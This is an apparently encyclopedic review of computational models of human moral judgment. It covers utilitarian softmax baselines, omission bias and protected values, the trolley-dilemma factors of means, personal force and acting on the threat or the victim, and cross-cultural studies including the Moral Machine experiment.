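# Computational models of human moral judgment: from the utilitarian baseline to context and culture

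## The utilitarian prediction and how people depart from it

A computational model of human moral judgment is a computer program or set of equations that takes a description of a moral dilemma and predicts how people will judge it, such as which option they will choose or how acceptable they will find an act. Psychologists use such models to test theories of moral reasoning. In artificial intelligence, the work goes back to MoralDM, a 2008 program that decides using rules and stored cases, and it now extends to language models. Researchers usually compare models against the simple prediction that people will favour the option with the best total outcome. People often depart from this prediction, and a model has to reproduce the pattern of those departures.

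### Describing judgments and justifying them

Data on participants' choices can show that most refused to divert the convoy. Whether they should have diverted it is a normative question, a question about what is right, and the data can't settle it. Readers easily confuse how people judge with what is right because psychologists use the names of ethical theories for patterns of response. Consequentialist theories hold that only the goodness of outcomes makes an act right or wrong. Utilitarianism, the best known of these, adds up the good and the harm to everyone affected. Deontology holds that moral rules forbid or require certain acts in themselves. Bartels (2007), in the psychology dissertation *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, leaves open which theory is correct and treats each as a way of reasoning that a person might follow. He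 adds that deontologists also care about outcomes, but hold that the rules outweigh outcomes wherever the rules apply.

People tend to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. This tendency is called "omission bias", and the word "bias" suggests that it is a mistake. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) describe the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that it is one. Suppose that John wants Ivan to eat something that will make him sick. John has only a few ways of getting Ivan to eat it and many ways of not preventing him, and Bennett thinks this kind of difference is morally irrelevant. Other philosophers think the distinction between doing and allowing matters a good deal. A model of people's moral judgments has to include the tendency whether or not it is a mistake.

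AI researchers have their own reasons for wanting a description of how people decide. In his dissertation on MoralDM, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani (2009) complains that most AI models of decision making just pick the option with the highest utility (the total value of its outcomes to the decision maker). He says they ignore the decision maker's culture, background knowledge and earlier experience, and so miss well-established findings about human decisions. He expects a model built on those findings to teach researchers something about human reasoning and to let decision-making programs handle a broader range of problems. The second expectation is about engineering, so success in predicting people's decisions would not by itself confirm it.

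### The baseline as a formula

The utilitarian baseline is a model that predicts people will choose or approve the option with the best total outcome. To get a number for an option, a modeller lists its possible outcomes, gives each a value v, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability p, and adds up the products:

U(option) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

If everyone always took the option with the higher total, nothing more would be necessary. But people disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so a useful model has to give a proportion. The standard device is the softmax function, which converts values into probabilities of choice. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, describes it as the last step in computational accounts of decision making. For two options a and b it takes this form, where exp is the exponential function:

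P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(a) − U(b))))

The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how strongly a difference in total value affects the choice. At β = 0, the totals have no effect and each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. As β grows, people choose the option with the higher total more reliably, until even a small difference almost always decides the choice. When the totals are equal, the formula gives 50% for any β.

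The baseline is utilitarian only because it limits the values in its formula to those of outcomes, and the same formula can include values from other sources. Crockett sums the value of the outcomes, the value an act has acquired through past reward and punishment, and a reflexive avoidance of harm, and the total determines the choice.

### The convoy

MoralDM's builders introduced their program with a dilemma from Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* (1999). A convoy of trucks is carrying food to a refugee camp in Africa during a famine, and nobody can deliver food by air. You then learn of a second, larger camp. Diverting the convoy to the larger camp would prevent 1,000 deaths there but cause 100 deaths in the first camp.

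If each death counts as −1 and the outcomes described in the story are certain, diverting the convoy totals −100 and letting it continue totals −1,000, a difference of 900 in favour of diverting. With β at 0.001, the formula predicts that 71% of people will divert the convoy. With β at 0.01, it predicts that practically everyone will. The prediction is never below 50% for any permitted value of β.

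Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) report in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* that participants tended not to divert the trucks. *The omission strategy* (2011), a paper on why people prefer to do harm by omission, describes the same tendency. Dehghani's dissertation puts the share who refused at 63%, though he does not say which of Ritov and Baron's experiments the figure comes from. If the figure is right, careless or confused answers cannot fully explain the baseline's poor fit, because they pull a result towards 50% but not past it. The formula gives 37% diverting only if β is about −0.0006, which would mean that people prefer more deaths to fewer. Something other than the total outcome must be affecting the judgment.

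The refusals might still rest on a belief about outcomes, though not the one the experimenters supplied. Bartels mentions colleagues who were testing whether participants doubt the story, for instance by hoping that the threatened victims will survive anyway. The convoy case gives a rough idea of how much doubt would justify refusing. If the 100 deaths are certain and diversion has only a probability p of saving the 1,000, a utilitarian should still divert whenever p is above one in ten. Mild scepticism therefore cannot explain the refusals, although a participant who thought the rescue almost sure to fail could refuse on utilitarian grounds. Bartels also describes research on people who follow moral rules because they expect rule-following to bring greater benefits in the long run. These people are also reasoning about consequences, but ones outside the story, so a model that counts only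 the deaths in the story will classify their answers as departures from utilitarianism.

### Rules about acts, and values that people will not trade

The explanation that shaped the modelling work is that many people judge the act by a rule. A deontological judgment follows such a rule, for example "do not kill", rather than the total outcome. Diverting the convoy breaks this rule because you cause 100 deaths, while letting it continue does not, even though ten times as many people die.

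Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, tied rules of this kind to particular values. They defined a protected value as one that resists trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They proposed that it arises from a deontological rule about action, so people care about their own participation in a transaction and not just its results. Dehghani and colleagues quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's definition of a "sacred value" as one that a moral community treats as having a transcendental significance that rules out comparing it or mixing it with secular values. People who hold such a value often become angry at the mere proposal of a trade.

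Work on MoralDM uses "protected values" and "sacred values" interchangeably, which does no harm for most purposes. But the two definitions call for different evidence. Baron and Spranca's definition requires asking individuals what they would accept, while Tetlock's requires asking what a group holds sacred, which Lim and Baron found varies between groups.

A sacred value is hard to model as just a very large utility, though that may be an economist's first thought. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that a person with such a value appears to act as if it had infinite utility, since no rival benefit is ever enough, but they doubt that the idea is coherent. Baron and Spranca object that anyone who really assigned infinite utility to a thing would spend all their effort and money on it and neglect everything else, which people plainly do not do. Infinite utilities also leave the choice formula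 without a prediction in the convoy dilemma. People die under either option, so if each death is infinitely bad, both totals are minus infinity and their difference is undefined.

Baron and Spranca also linked protected values to quantity insensitivity, the tendency to give little weight to how many people or things an outcome affects. A person who regards causing an extinction as impermissible is more likely than others to say that causing the extinction of one species is as wrong as causing the extinction of five. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, gives the example of judging one abortion to be as bad as 100.

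These ideas tend to travel together, and writing them into the formula helps to keep them apart. Let S be the number of deaths that acting prevents, H the number that it causes, and c a penalty that a person attaches to causing harm by acting. The chance of acting becomes

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S − H − c)))

Omission bias means that c is greater than zero. In the convoy case, most people will refuse once c exceeds 900, but if c is 950, they will change their answer if the diversion saves 1,100 people instead of 1,000. They have a strong omission bias but are fully sensitive to quantity. Quantity insensitivity changes the formula differently. S and H count for less than their actual numbers, so adding more lives hardly changes the answer. A sacred value in the strict sense means that no S, however large, would lead the person to act.

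### What Ritov and Baron found

If protected values are rules about action, people who hold one should show an especially large omission bias where that value is at stake. Ritov and Baron tested this prediction with scenarios, including the convoy, in which the only way to get the best result for a resource is to cause it a smaller harm. In another, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the changed water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. In a third, a logging company owns 1,000 square miles of old-growth forest and will exchange it for 100 square miles of similar land inside a national park, where it will cut down every tree.

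Participants said whether they would act and then gave a threshold. For the dam, this was the largest number of species lost downstream at which they would still open it. Dividing that number by 20, the number of species lost if nobody acts, gives a score between 0 and 1. A strict utilitarian would accept up to 19 losses and score 0.95, while someone who would not open the dam if even one species were lost would score 0. Later, participants read a description of an act, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and said either that they did not object to it, that it was acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or that it was unacceptable however great the benefits. Ritov and Baron counted anyone who chose the last response as holding a protected value for that resource.

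Protected values were associated with omission bias in all three of Ritov and Baron's experiments. They were more weakly linked to disregard for numbers. In two experiments, people with protected values tended slightly to disregard how many acts were involved, which Ritov and Baron treat as analogous to disregarding the quantity of outcomes. In one experiment, some people were also more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the value is absolute, since people should not sacrifice an absolute value for either purpose.

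The two measures may correlate partly because their questions are similar. A person who says that causing an extinction is unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" has nearly answered the dam question already. However, a participant may have money in mind when reading about benefits, whereas the dam question weighs fish against fish. The threshold score is the weaker measure because people who reason differently can get the same score. Someone who attaches a penalty of 15 species to acting, and otherwise counts every species in full, will stop at 5 and score 0.25. Someone who barely attends to numbers might give the same answer. To tell these people apart, an experimenter has to vary the quantities and see whether the answers change.

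In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave the dam, convoy and forest dilemmas to 74 undergraduates. Half answered in Ritov and Baron's format, which required them to produce a threshold. The other half said yes or no to five versions of each dilemma, in which acting caused 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the harm that would follow from doing nothing. Their score was the highest level of harm they accepted.

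In Ritov and Baron's format, students who held more of the three relevant protected values had lower average thresholds, as in the earlier result (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 and 1 are perfect relationships and 0 is none). With the five questions, the relationship reversed, and students with more protected values accepted more harm for the larger good (0.38). Protected values on unrelated matters, such as jailing people for nonviolent political views, showed no statistically reliable relationship with the scores. This suggests that the effect is tied to the particular resource more than to a general preference for rules, though with about 37 students in each half, Bartels and Medin could not rule out the latter.

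Bartels and Medin explain the reversal by attention. They suggest that people asked for a single threshold think about whether to do any harm at all, while people asked a series of questions with rising numbers infer that some trade is acceptable and attend to the balance of harm and benefit. They compare this to an owner who is reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, after deciding to sell, wants the best price possible because of the same attachment. The study did not measure attention, so this explanation is a conjecture, and they say they still need independent evidence for it. In a footnote, they credit Baron with the alternative that the apparently greater sensitivity to quantity in the second format may partly be greater readiness to act. A student who says yes five times scores 0.9 and one who says no five times scores 0, even if neither looked at the numbers.

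Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, also found protected values linked to a preference for acting. Given environmental scenarios, their participants more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to. In reply, Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that protected values against omissions must be relatively rare, because a ban on omitting is a command to act, and such commands could multiply without limit. They also replicated the original correlation between protected values and omission bias. That correlation thus appears repeatedly with one kind of question and disappears or reverses with others. A modeller therefore cannot predict the answer from a label such as "human life is sacred here" alone, because the answer also depends on whether the value works as a prohibition or as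 a duty to help, and on how the experimenter asks the question.

In Bartels and Medin's data, the link between sacred values and refusals has the weakest support in the convoy case, the one that modellers took up. So many of the students held a protected value for human life that too few others were left for comparison, and the difference between the groups was not reliable in either format. The refusals are a good reason to doubt the baseline, but this evidence gives weaker grounds for thinking that a sacred value produces them.

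### Choices, ratings and blame

Researchers studying moral judgment sometimes ask people what they would do. They also collect permissibility ratings, in which participants say how acceptable an act is, usually on a numbered scale. In other experiments, they ask how much blame someone deserves, or let a third party punish the person who did the harm, as in *The omission strategy*. Spranca and colleagues had participants rate both the actor's morality and the decision.

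These measures can differ for good reasons. A choice is a comparison between options, so the softmax formula applies to it directly. A rating usually concerns a single act, and in some dilemmas people may find both options permissible, or neither. Someone can rate diverting the convoy as acceptable and still decline to give the order. To predict ratings, the baseline needs an extra assumption, for example that approval rises steadily with the difference between the two totals. Blame also depends on facts about the agent, such as intentions, that a count of deaths leaves out.

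Some experiments also ask about feelings. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, gave participants hypothetical decisions and asked them to evaluate the choice of an option whose outcome was known, or to say how they would feel about an outcome that happened by chance. A person can feel terrible about a bad outcome without thinking anyone chose wrongly, so a modeller who pools the two kinds of answer risks mixing regret with moral judgment.

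Even on the same scale, people's ratings depend on how the decisions are presented. In Bartels (2008), participants rated their approval of decisions to harm. When they saw one decision by itself, their approval depended on whether they endorsed moral rules and on their style of thinking. When they saw two side by side, total harm influenced approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not. The utilitarian baseline therefore predicts judgments better when decisions are shown side by side, and a model's reported accuracy depends partly on the presentation used to collect the data.

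### The order of the modelling task

Once the baseline is in place, the modeller decides which contextual factors to represent. A contextual factor is a feature of a dilemma, other than its total outcome, that changes people's judgment of it, such as whether the harm comes from an act or an omission. The modeller then finds out which of these factors carry different weight in different cultures, since those parts of the model must stay adjustable. Next, the modeller turns the written dilemma into a form that a program can use, and can unintentionally describe each case in whatever way makes the program succeed. The modeller then builds the model from explicit rules, weights fitted to data, or a language model. Adapting it to several cultures requires judgments from people in each of them. Finally, the modeller compares the model's answers with human answers that were not used to build it,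 and with the baseline's answers on the same cases.

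## Choosing the contextual factors a model must represent

Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track where it will kill one, but are outraged by the idea of a surgeon killing a hospital visitor so that her organs can save five patients. Both cases trade one life for five, so the utilitarian baseline gives them the same answer. But as Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) point out in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, the cases also differ in the type of action, the physical distance and the kind of victim, so a modeller couldn't tell from these two cases alone which difference matters.

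Psychologists isolate contextual factors by writing pairs of stories that differ in as few features as possible. A factor belongs in a model if it changes judgments when outcomes are equal, if the change replicates with other stories and participants, and if no factor already in the model explains it. The last condition is the hardest to establish because the features of harmful acts tend to occur together. Pushing someone, for example, usually involves standing near them, touching them and using muscular force.

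### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) reports that a great majority of people accept the sacrifice in the switch dilemma, but only a small minority accept it in the footbridge dilemma. The man's body stops the trolley, so he is a means to the rescue. The worker's death is a side effect, since the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty.

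Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, explains moral judgments with tacit rules. He borrows the approach from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, in which speakers follow a grammar without being able to state it. In his account, people are intuitive lawyers who turn a story into a description of acts and then apply two legal rules. The first prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly deliberate harmful contact without consent. The second is the principle of double effect, which on a common reading can permit harm that the agent foresees as a side effect of doing good, but not harm that the agent intends as a means. Mikhail also suggests that this moral faculty is innate, and says there is at least modest support for that claim. A modeller can use the two rules without deciding whether they are innate.

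Comparing the footbridge and switch cases cannot isolate the effect of using someone as a means, because the footbridge case also involves pushing. In the loop dilemma, which has no pushing, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main line ahead of the five workers. One person stands on the side track, and his body will stop the trolley, so he is used as a means. In a matching version, a heavy weight behind him stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect.

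Earlier experiments by Mikhail and by the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues found that people judged the loop case more harshly, but two later tests did not. Waldmann and Dieterich had students in Göttingen read about a train heading for a bus with 10 passengers, which an employee could divert towards a bus with 2. On a scale from 1 (definitely should not act) to 6 (definitely should), the average was 4.74 when harming the 2 passengers was a means of saving the 10 and 4.85 when it was a side effect. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) compared the loop case with the weight version and also found no reliable difference. Both teams attribute the earlier result to the wording of the stories, which called the man a "heavy object" in the loop version.

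These null results don't rule out a modest effect. Waldmann and Dieterich had about 40 people per version, and their data are compatible with a true difference of half a point. Greene and colleagues report a 97% chance of detecting a small effect, but they count even a very weak trend as detection. With groups of their size (152 and 74) and the usual threshold for statistical significance, a rough calculation puts the chance of detecting a small effect at only about 30%.

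Their own reanalysis of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study suggests the opposite. Participants had used a seven-point scale, where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Among the dilemmas in which nobody used muscular force on the victim, harm as a means had an average rating of 3.58 and harm as a side effect 4.25. However, the dilemmas also differ in other ways, which may contribute to the gap.

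To account for this factor, a model must represent what causes what and what the agent is trying to achieve, both of which are missing from a list of acts and deaths. One workable test is to ask whether the rescue would still succeed if the victim weren't there. In the loop case it would fail, because the trolley would continue around the loop to the five workers.

### Acting on the threat or on the victim

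Waldmann and Dieterich think that people respond to whether the agent intervenes on the threat or on the victim. In one of their stories, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill 9 guests. In one version, someone could act on the threat by throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill 1 guest. In the other, someone could act on the victim by throwing 1 guest onto the bomb.

They wrote three more pairs with the same structure. In the first pair, a virus threatens 4 patients with paraplegia. In one version, staff could redirect it through the ventilation into a room with 1 patient, and in the other, they could take bone marrow from 1 patient, who would then become paraplegic. In the second pair, a torpedo is about to hit a boat with 6 soldiers. In one version, destroying it by remote control would sink a submarine with 3 soldiers, and in the other, 3 soldiers could be ordered to steer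 their boat to draw the torpedo. The third pair is the train story. The employee could divert the train in one version, and in the other, use a truck to push a line of cars, which would push the smaller bus onto the track.

Fifty-six students judged the dilemmas, each seeing either the threat versions or the victim versions. In all four stories, students tended to favour acting on the threat and oppose acting on the victim. The effect size was d = 1.71, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. This is very large, probably in part because averaging each student's answers over several stories evens out noise. In the second experiment, which used only the train story, the average rating was 4.85 for acting on the threat and 3.73 for acting on the victim (d = 0.83). Even the lower average slightly favoured acting.

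The second experiment also helps test whether the earlier results reflect the use of people as a means, since people harmed by an intervention on the victim are usually a means to the rescue. Students rated the loop version of the train story well above the version that pushes the 2 passengers' bus onto the track (d = 0.75), even though both versions use the passengers as a means.

Waldmann and Dieterich suggest that people focus on whatever the agent acts on and compare its path with and without the act, which they call "intervention myopia". Someone who focuses on the train sees 10 people harmed on one path and 2 on the other. Someone who focuses on the smaller bus sees 2 people who would be safe if left alone, and gives less weight to the 10 in the background. The experiments did not measure attention, so its role remains a hypothesis.

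In pilot research, participants who saw both versions of a story noticed the similarity and carried their judgment from one to the other. A model fitted to side-by-side judgments may therefore give this factor too little weight. To represent the factor, a model must record whether the act first moves or alters the source of the danger or a person who would otherwise be safe.

### Personal force

Greene and colleagues define personal force as force generated by the agent's muscles that directly hits the victim. Pushing someone with your hands or a rigid pole counts, but shooting them does not, because an explosion supplies the force. Pulling a lever that drops a weight on them does not count either.

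One experiment used four versions of the footbridge dilemma, with participants recruited in public places in New York and Boston. A bystander could push the victim with his hands, push him with a pole, open a trapdoor with a switch beside him, or open it with a switch far away. Each participant read one version and rated how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. (The paper gives 620 participants, but the four groups it lists add up to 468.) Neither distance nor touching the victim made a reliable difference, but people judged pushing with a pole less acceptable than opening the trapdoor with the nearby switch (d = 0.40).

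An online experiment with 91 people replicated the result with a different story. A speedboat is carrying too much weight to reach five drowning swimmers in time, and the agent can save them by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. On the seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory, pushing him by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing him with an oar 2.33. Accelerating so that he falls off the back averaged 3.3 (d = 0.69 compared with the oar version).

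An earlier study attributed the effect to physical contact, but these experiments suggest that it comes from personal force. A model that encodes contact will wrongly distinguish pushing with hands from pushing with a pole. The choice between acting on the threat and acting on the victim cannot explain the result either, since every version of the footbridge story acts on the victim. Conversely, personal force cannot explain why students objected to moving the bus in Waldmann and Dieterich's train story, because a truck does the pushing.

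Greene and colleagues also checked whether participants expected outcomes other than those described. After the dilemma, people estimated how likely Joe's plan was to go as described, better or worse. Those who expected it to go worse found the act less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the analysis adjusted for these estimates. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that people may have made up the estimates afterwards to justify their judgments. Collecting them is still useful because the comparison requires participants to believe that the outcomes are equal, and describing them as equal doesn't guarantee this.

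### Factors that work in combination

In all these footbridge cases, the victim is used as a means. To find out whether personal force matters when he isn't, Greene and colleagues put him on a narrow bridge between Joe and the switch that would divert the trolley. In one version, Joe must push him out of the way to reach the switch. In the other, Joe collides with him while running for the switch and knocks him off. They compared these with the two loop cases, which involve no personal force. The deliberate push got lower ratings than the loop cases, but the collision did not. The combination of intention and personal force accounted for only about 2% of the variation left after the other effects. The paper also reports no overall effect of personal force, though the test statistic it prints would normally indicate one.

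The 19 reanalysed dilemmas show the same pattern. These are the average ratings, where a higher number means more permissible:

| | Side effect | Means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Without personal force, harming someone as a means lowers the average by 0.67. With harm as a side effect, personal force raises it by 0.28, which is not a reliable difference. If the two shifts simply added up, dilemmas with both features would average 3.86, but the actual figure is 2.92. In the choice formula, the penalty c for causing harm can take this into account:

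c = c₀ + c₁M + c₂F + c₃MF

M is 1 if the harm is a means, F is 1 if it involves personal force, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term applies only when both are 1. A modeller would have to estimate these weights from choices, because differences between ratings are not in the same units as lives.

M is hard to code because different tests for it can disagree. Greene and colleagues treat pushing the man out of the way as an intended harm, because Joe has to do it to reach the switch. But the rescue would succeed just as well if the man weren't there, so the harm is a side effect under the test suggested by the loop case. They recognise that Joe doesn't use this victim as he would use the man on the footbridge, and suggest that this may be why the act received a fairly high rating. A more precise model would record separately whether the agent deliberately does something to the victim and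 whether the plan needs the victim's body.

### Intention and relationships

In these experiments, "intention" refers to whether harm is part of the agent's plan, but it can also refer to what the agent believes. Trolley cases are of little use for studying belief because the agent always knows that someone will die. Psychologists instead vary what a person thinks and what actually happens. For example, someone might serve a guest a harmless powder, thinking it is sugar in one case and poison in the other. The guest is fine in both cases, but people condemn the attempted poisoning, and a model based only on outcomes can't distinguish them. According to Greene and Young's (2020) review of the neuroscience of morality, brain systems that represent mental states inform the values people give to actions and outcomes. A model must therefore represent the agent's beliefs and goals separately from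 events.

The agent's relationship to the people affected is another candidate, but the experiments above provide no estimate of its effect because Joe is a bystander with no stated tie to any of the workmen. A suitable test would keep the switch dilemma but make the person on the side track Joe's brother. The outcomes would still be the same if each life counted equally.

A model could represent the relationship in two ways. Cushman notes that a system that evaluates outcomes could value nearby and faraway lives differently. If a brother's death counts as much as the deaths of 20 strangers, Joe should still divert the trolley when it threatens 21 strangers. A relationship might instead create a duty, as a surgeon's role might forbid her from killing a visitor however many lives it would save. An experimenter could distinguish these two possibilities by raising the number of people at risk.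 In either case, the model needs information about who is related to whom and in what role, which a count of deaths omits.

### Why the act itself might carry value

A list of weights can fit known cases without showing how to handle new ones. Greene and colleagues leave open whether pulling someone is the same as pushing them, or whether throwing counts as personal force. An account of the mental process behind the factors could help answer such questions.

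Cushman's account is that people attach value to acts as well as to outcomes. He takes the distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from reward. A model-based algorithm stores a map of which acts lead to which results and uses it to find the best outcome. If it values all lives about equally, it favours saving five in both trolley cases. A model-free algorithm has no map. It stores a value for each act in each situation and adjusts that value after experience:

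new value = old value + α(reward − old value)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. In Cushman's example, an act with a stored value of 1.3 earns a reward of 2.0, which raises the stored value to 1.5, so α is about 0.29. The stored value contains no information about why the act was rewarding. This may explain why, under some conditions, rats trained to press a lever for food keep pressing it after they are full.

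Pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, so it acquires a negative value, while flipping a switch does not. Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, but Cushman cites evidence that people can also learn such values by watching others or from instruction. He extends the idea to plans. Using someone as a means requires the subgoal "harm a person", which has led to bad outcomes in the past, unlike the subgoal "divert a train". He also connects the idea to omission bias, since the brain's model-free system attaches value mainly to available acts and much less to doing nothing.

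Some of the evidence comes from studies of pretend violence. When participants performed acts such as firing a fake gun at someone, their blood vessels constricted, a response associated with aversion. The response was stronger than when they watched the same acts or made similar harmless movements, even though they expected no injury. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish distress at an action from distress at its outcome. As Cushman describes the research, participants said how upset they would be by, for instance, stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a football player break his leg. Distress at actions strongly predicted nonutilitarian judgments, even when the distress ratings and moral judgments were collected two years apart, while distress at outcomes predicted them weakly at best. This correlation doesn't establish that the distress produces the judgments.

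The account also predicts that people should judge pushing someone with your buttocks less harshly than pushing with your hands, even when contact and force are equal, because it is a less typical way to hurt someone. Personal force alone would not predict this difference. Cushman left this test to future research. If he is right, a model should represent how typical an act is as a way of causing harm, and personal force is a rough stand-in for that.

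Crockett adds together model-based values, model-free values and a third kind, the reflexive avoidance of harm, which comes from what she calls a Pavlovian system. She uses this reflex to explain the difference between means and side effects. A person works through a dilemma as a tree of possible events, and the reflex prunes, or reduces the weight of, any branch that contains something aversive. Suppose that an act saves five people and kills one, that each life saved counts as 1 and each death as −1, and that a pruned branch keeps a share λ of its weight. If the death is a side effect, it sits on its own branch, so the act is worth 5 − λ. If the death is a means, saving the five comes after it on the same branch, so the act is worth only 4λ. Without pruning (λ = 1), the act is worth 4 in both cases. At λ = 0.5, it is worth 4.5 when the death is a side effect and 2 when it is a means.

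The value of acting never falls below zero in this calculation, so if doing nothing counts as zero, the softmax formula predicts that at least half of people will act. The model can predict that a majority will refuse only if Crockett's other two systems weigh against the act. She expects this when the harm involves physical contact, though the pole and oar cases suggest that her account should refer to pushing more generally.

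Her example of the means effect also has another possible explanation. She compares dropping a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path with diverting the trolley towards him. People may judge the trapdoor worse because it acts on the victim, whereas the diversion acts on the threat. The loop cases avoid this problem. Both pruning and Cushman's subgoals predict a difference in those cases, but the two later experiments did not find one.

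### What to include

On this evidence, the strongest case is for modelling whether the agent acts on the threat or on the victim, and whether the agent uses personal force to harm someone as a means. A model should include harm as a means without personal force only provisionally, and it can leave out physical contact and distance. Most of the samples are small or narrow, so these studies only partly meet the replication condition. Researchers have since tested some of these factors in many countries, which is a harder test than giving new stories to similar participants.

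| Factor | Contrasting cases | Effect | What must be encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or victim | Throw a bomb onto a patio with 1 guest, or throw 1 guest onto the bomb, to save 9 | Acting on the victim judged worse: d = 1.71 over four stories, 0.83 for the train story alone | What the act moves or alters first, and whether it is the danger or a person |
| Means or side effect, without personal force | On the loop track, the victim or a weight stops the trolley | No reliable difference in two experiments; 3.58 against 4.25 out of 7 in the reanalysis | The causal chain, the agent's goal, and whether the plan needs the victim |
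| Personal force, victim as a means | Push the victim with a pole, or open a trapdoor | Pushing judged worse: d = 0.40, and 0.69 in the speedboat story | What produces the force that hits the victim |
| Personal force combined with intention | Push a man aside to reach a switch, or collide with him on the way | Only the deliberate push judged worse; about 2% of remaining variation | Both features and a term for their combination |
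| Physical contact | Push with hands, or with a pole or oar | No reliable difference | Nothing beyond personal force |
| Act or omission | Give a poison, or withhold an antidote | Acting judged worse; size depends on the question format | Whether the agent's act causes the harm |
| Agent's beliefs | Serve a harmless powder believing it is poison, or believing it is sugar | Attempted harm condemned; not measured in the trolley experiments | Beliefs and goals, separately from events |
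| Relationship | The person on the side track is a stranger, or the agent's brother | Not measured in these experiments | Who is related to whom, and each person's role |

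## Finding which factors vary between cultures

Most of these contextual factors were found in studies of people living in the United States or Germany. Before using a model elsewhere, a modeller needs to know which of its weights can stay the same and which must change. Several large studies now compare countries, but saying that moral judgment varies between cultures can easily conflate three different findings.

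### Level, ranking and effect

Moral judgments may differ between countries in level, with people in one country less often accepting the sacrifice of one person to save several, whatever the dilemma. The two groups may also rank dilemmas differently, for instance if only one of them finds the footbridge case more acceptable than the switch case. Or they may differ in effect, with a factor such as personal force changing judgments more in one group than in the other.

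The penalty for causing harm from the previous section shows how these are related. Let each group g have its own weights:

c(g) = c₀(g) + c₁(g)M + c₂(g)F + c₃(g)MF

If two groups differ only in c₀, one is more reluctant in every dilemma, but both rank the dilemmas in the same order. If they differ in c₂, personal force matters more to one group. A difference of this kind changes the ranking only if it is large enough to reverse the order of two dilemmas, so groups with quite different weights can still agree on the ranking.

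When two countries differ only in their overall acceptance of sacrifice, percentages can make it look as if contextual factors affect them differently. Suppose that 90% of people in one country accept the sacrifice in the switch case and 60% accept it in the footbridge case. People in a second country have the same weights except for a higher c₀, which lowers acceptance in the switch case to 67%. The softmax formula then predicts 25% for the footbridge case. The gap between the dilemmas is 30 points in the first country and 42 in the second, although the contextual factors have the same weights in both. A modeller should therefore compare fitted weights between countries and treat gaps in percentages with caution.

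### Which values people protect

For an unpublished 1997 manuscript, Lim and Baron gave the same English questionnaire to 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States. It listed 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. A value counted as protected if the student said the action should not be allowed under any circumstances.

Students gave this answer 54.5% of the time, with no reliable difference between the countries, but the actions they opposed varied by country. Among the Americans, 73% absolutely opposed profiting from business in countries that seriously violate human rights, compared with 57% of the Malaysians and 54% of the Singaporeans. For fishing with explosives that damage coral reefs, the figures were 51%, 78% and 71%. Human rights therefore ranked above coral reefs in the American sample and below them in the other two.

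Lim and Baron expected the countries to differ by category, such as rights or the environment, but found no such pattern. They attribute most of the differences they did find to government policy or tradition, and the coral reef result to local concern. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, so they don't help a modeller predict which values people in a fourth country would protect.

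The questionnaire also tested quantity insensitivity by asking whether an action is worse if twice as many people do it. For actions that they opposed absolutely, Malaysians agreed 48% of the time, Singaporeans 33% and Americans 39%. Malaysians also agreed more often about actions that they opposed less strictly (57%, against 42% in each of the other countries). Agreement was therefore lower for protected values by 9 points in Malaysia and Singapore and by 3 in the United States, and these drops did not differ reliably. This suggests that a protected value reduces attention to quantity about as much in each country.

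### Which lives people choose to spare

The largest dataset comes from a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, users had to choose whether the car would stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another.

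The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six concerned the characters: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car would have to swerve to spare them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two focused on each character attribute and one entirely random. The program set the other three attributes at random in every dilemma.

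This randomisation lets Awad and colleagues estimate the effect of one attribute while the others vary. Their measure, the average marginal component effect, is the average change in a character's chance of being spared when one attribute changes. For age, it is

effect of age = P(spared if young) − P(spared if elderly)

averaged over the combinations of the other attributes. The result was 0.49. Since one group always dies, the two probabilities add up to about 1, which means that users spared the young in roughly three quarters of the dilemmas that set them against the old. The preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were also strong, while the preference for keeping the car on course was weak.

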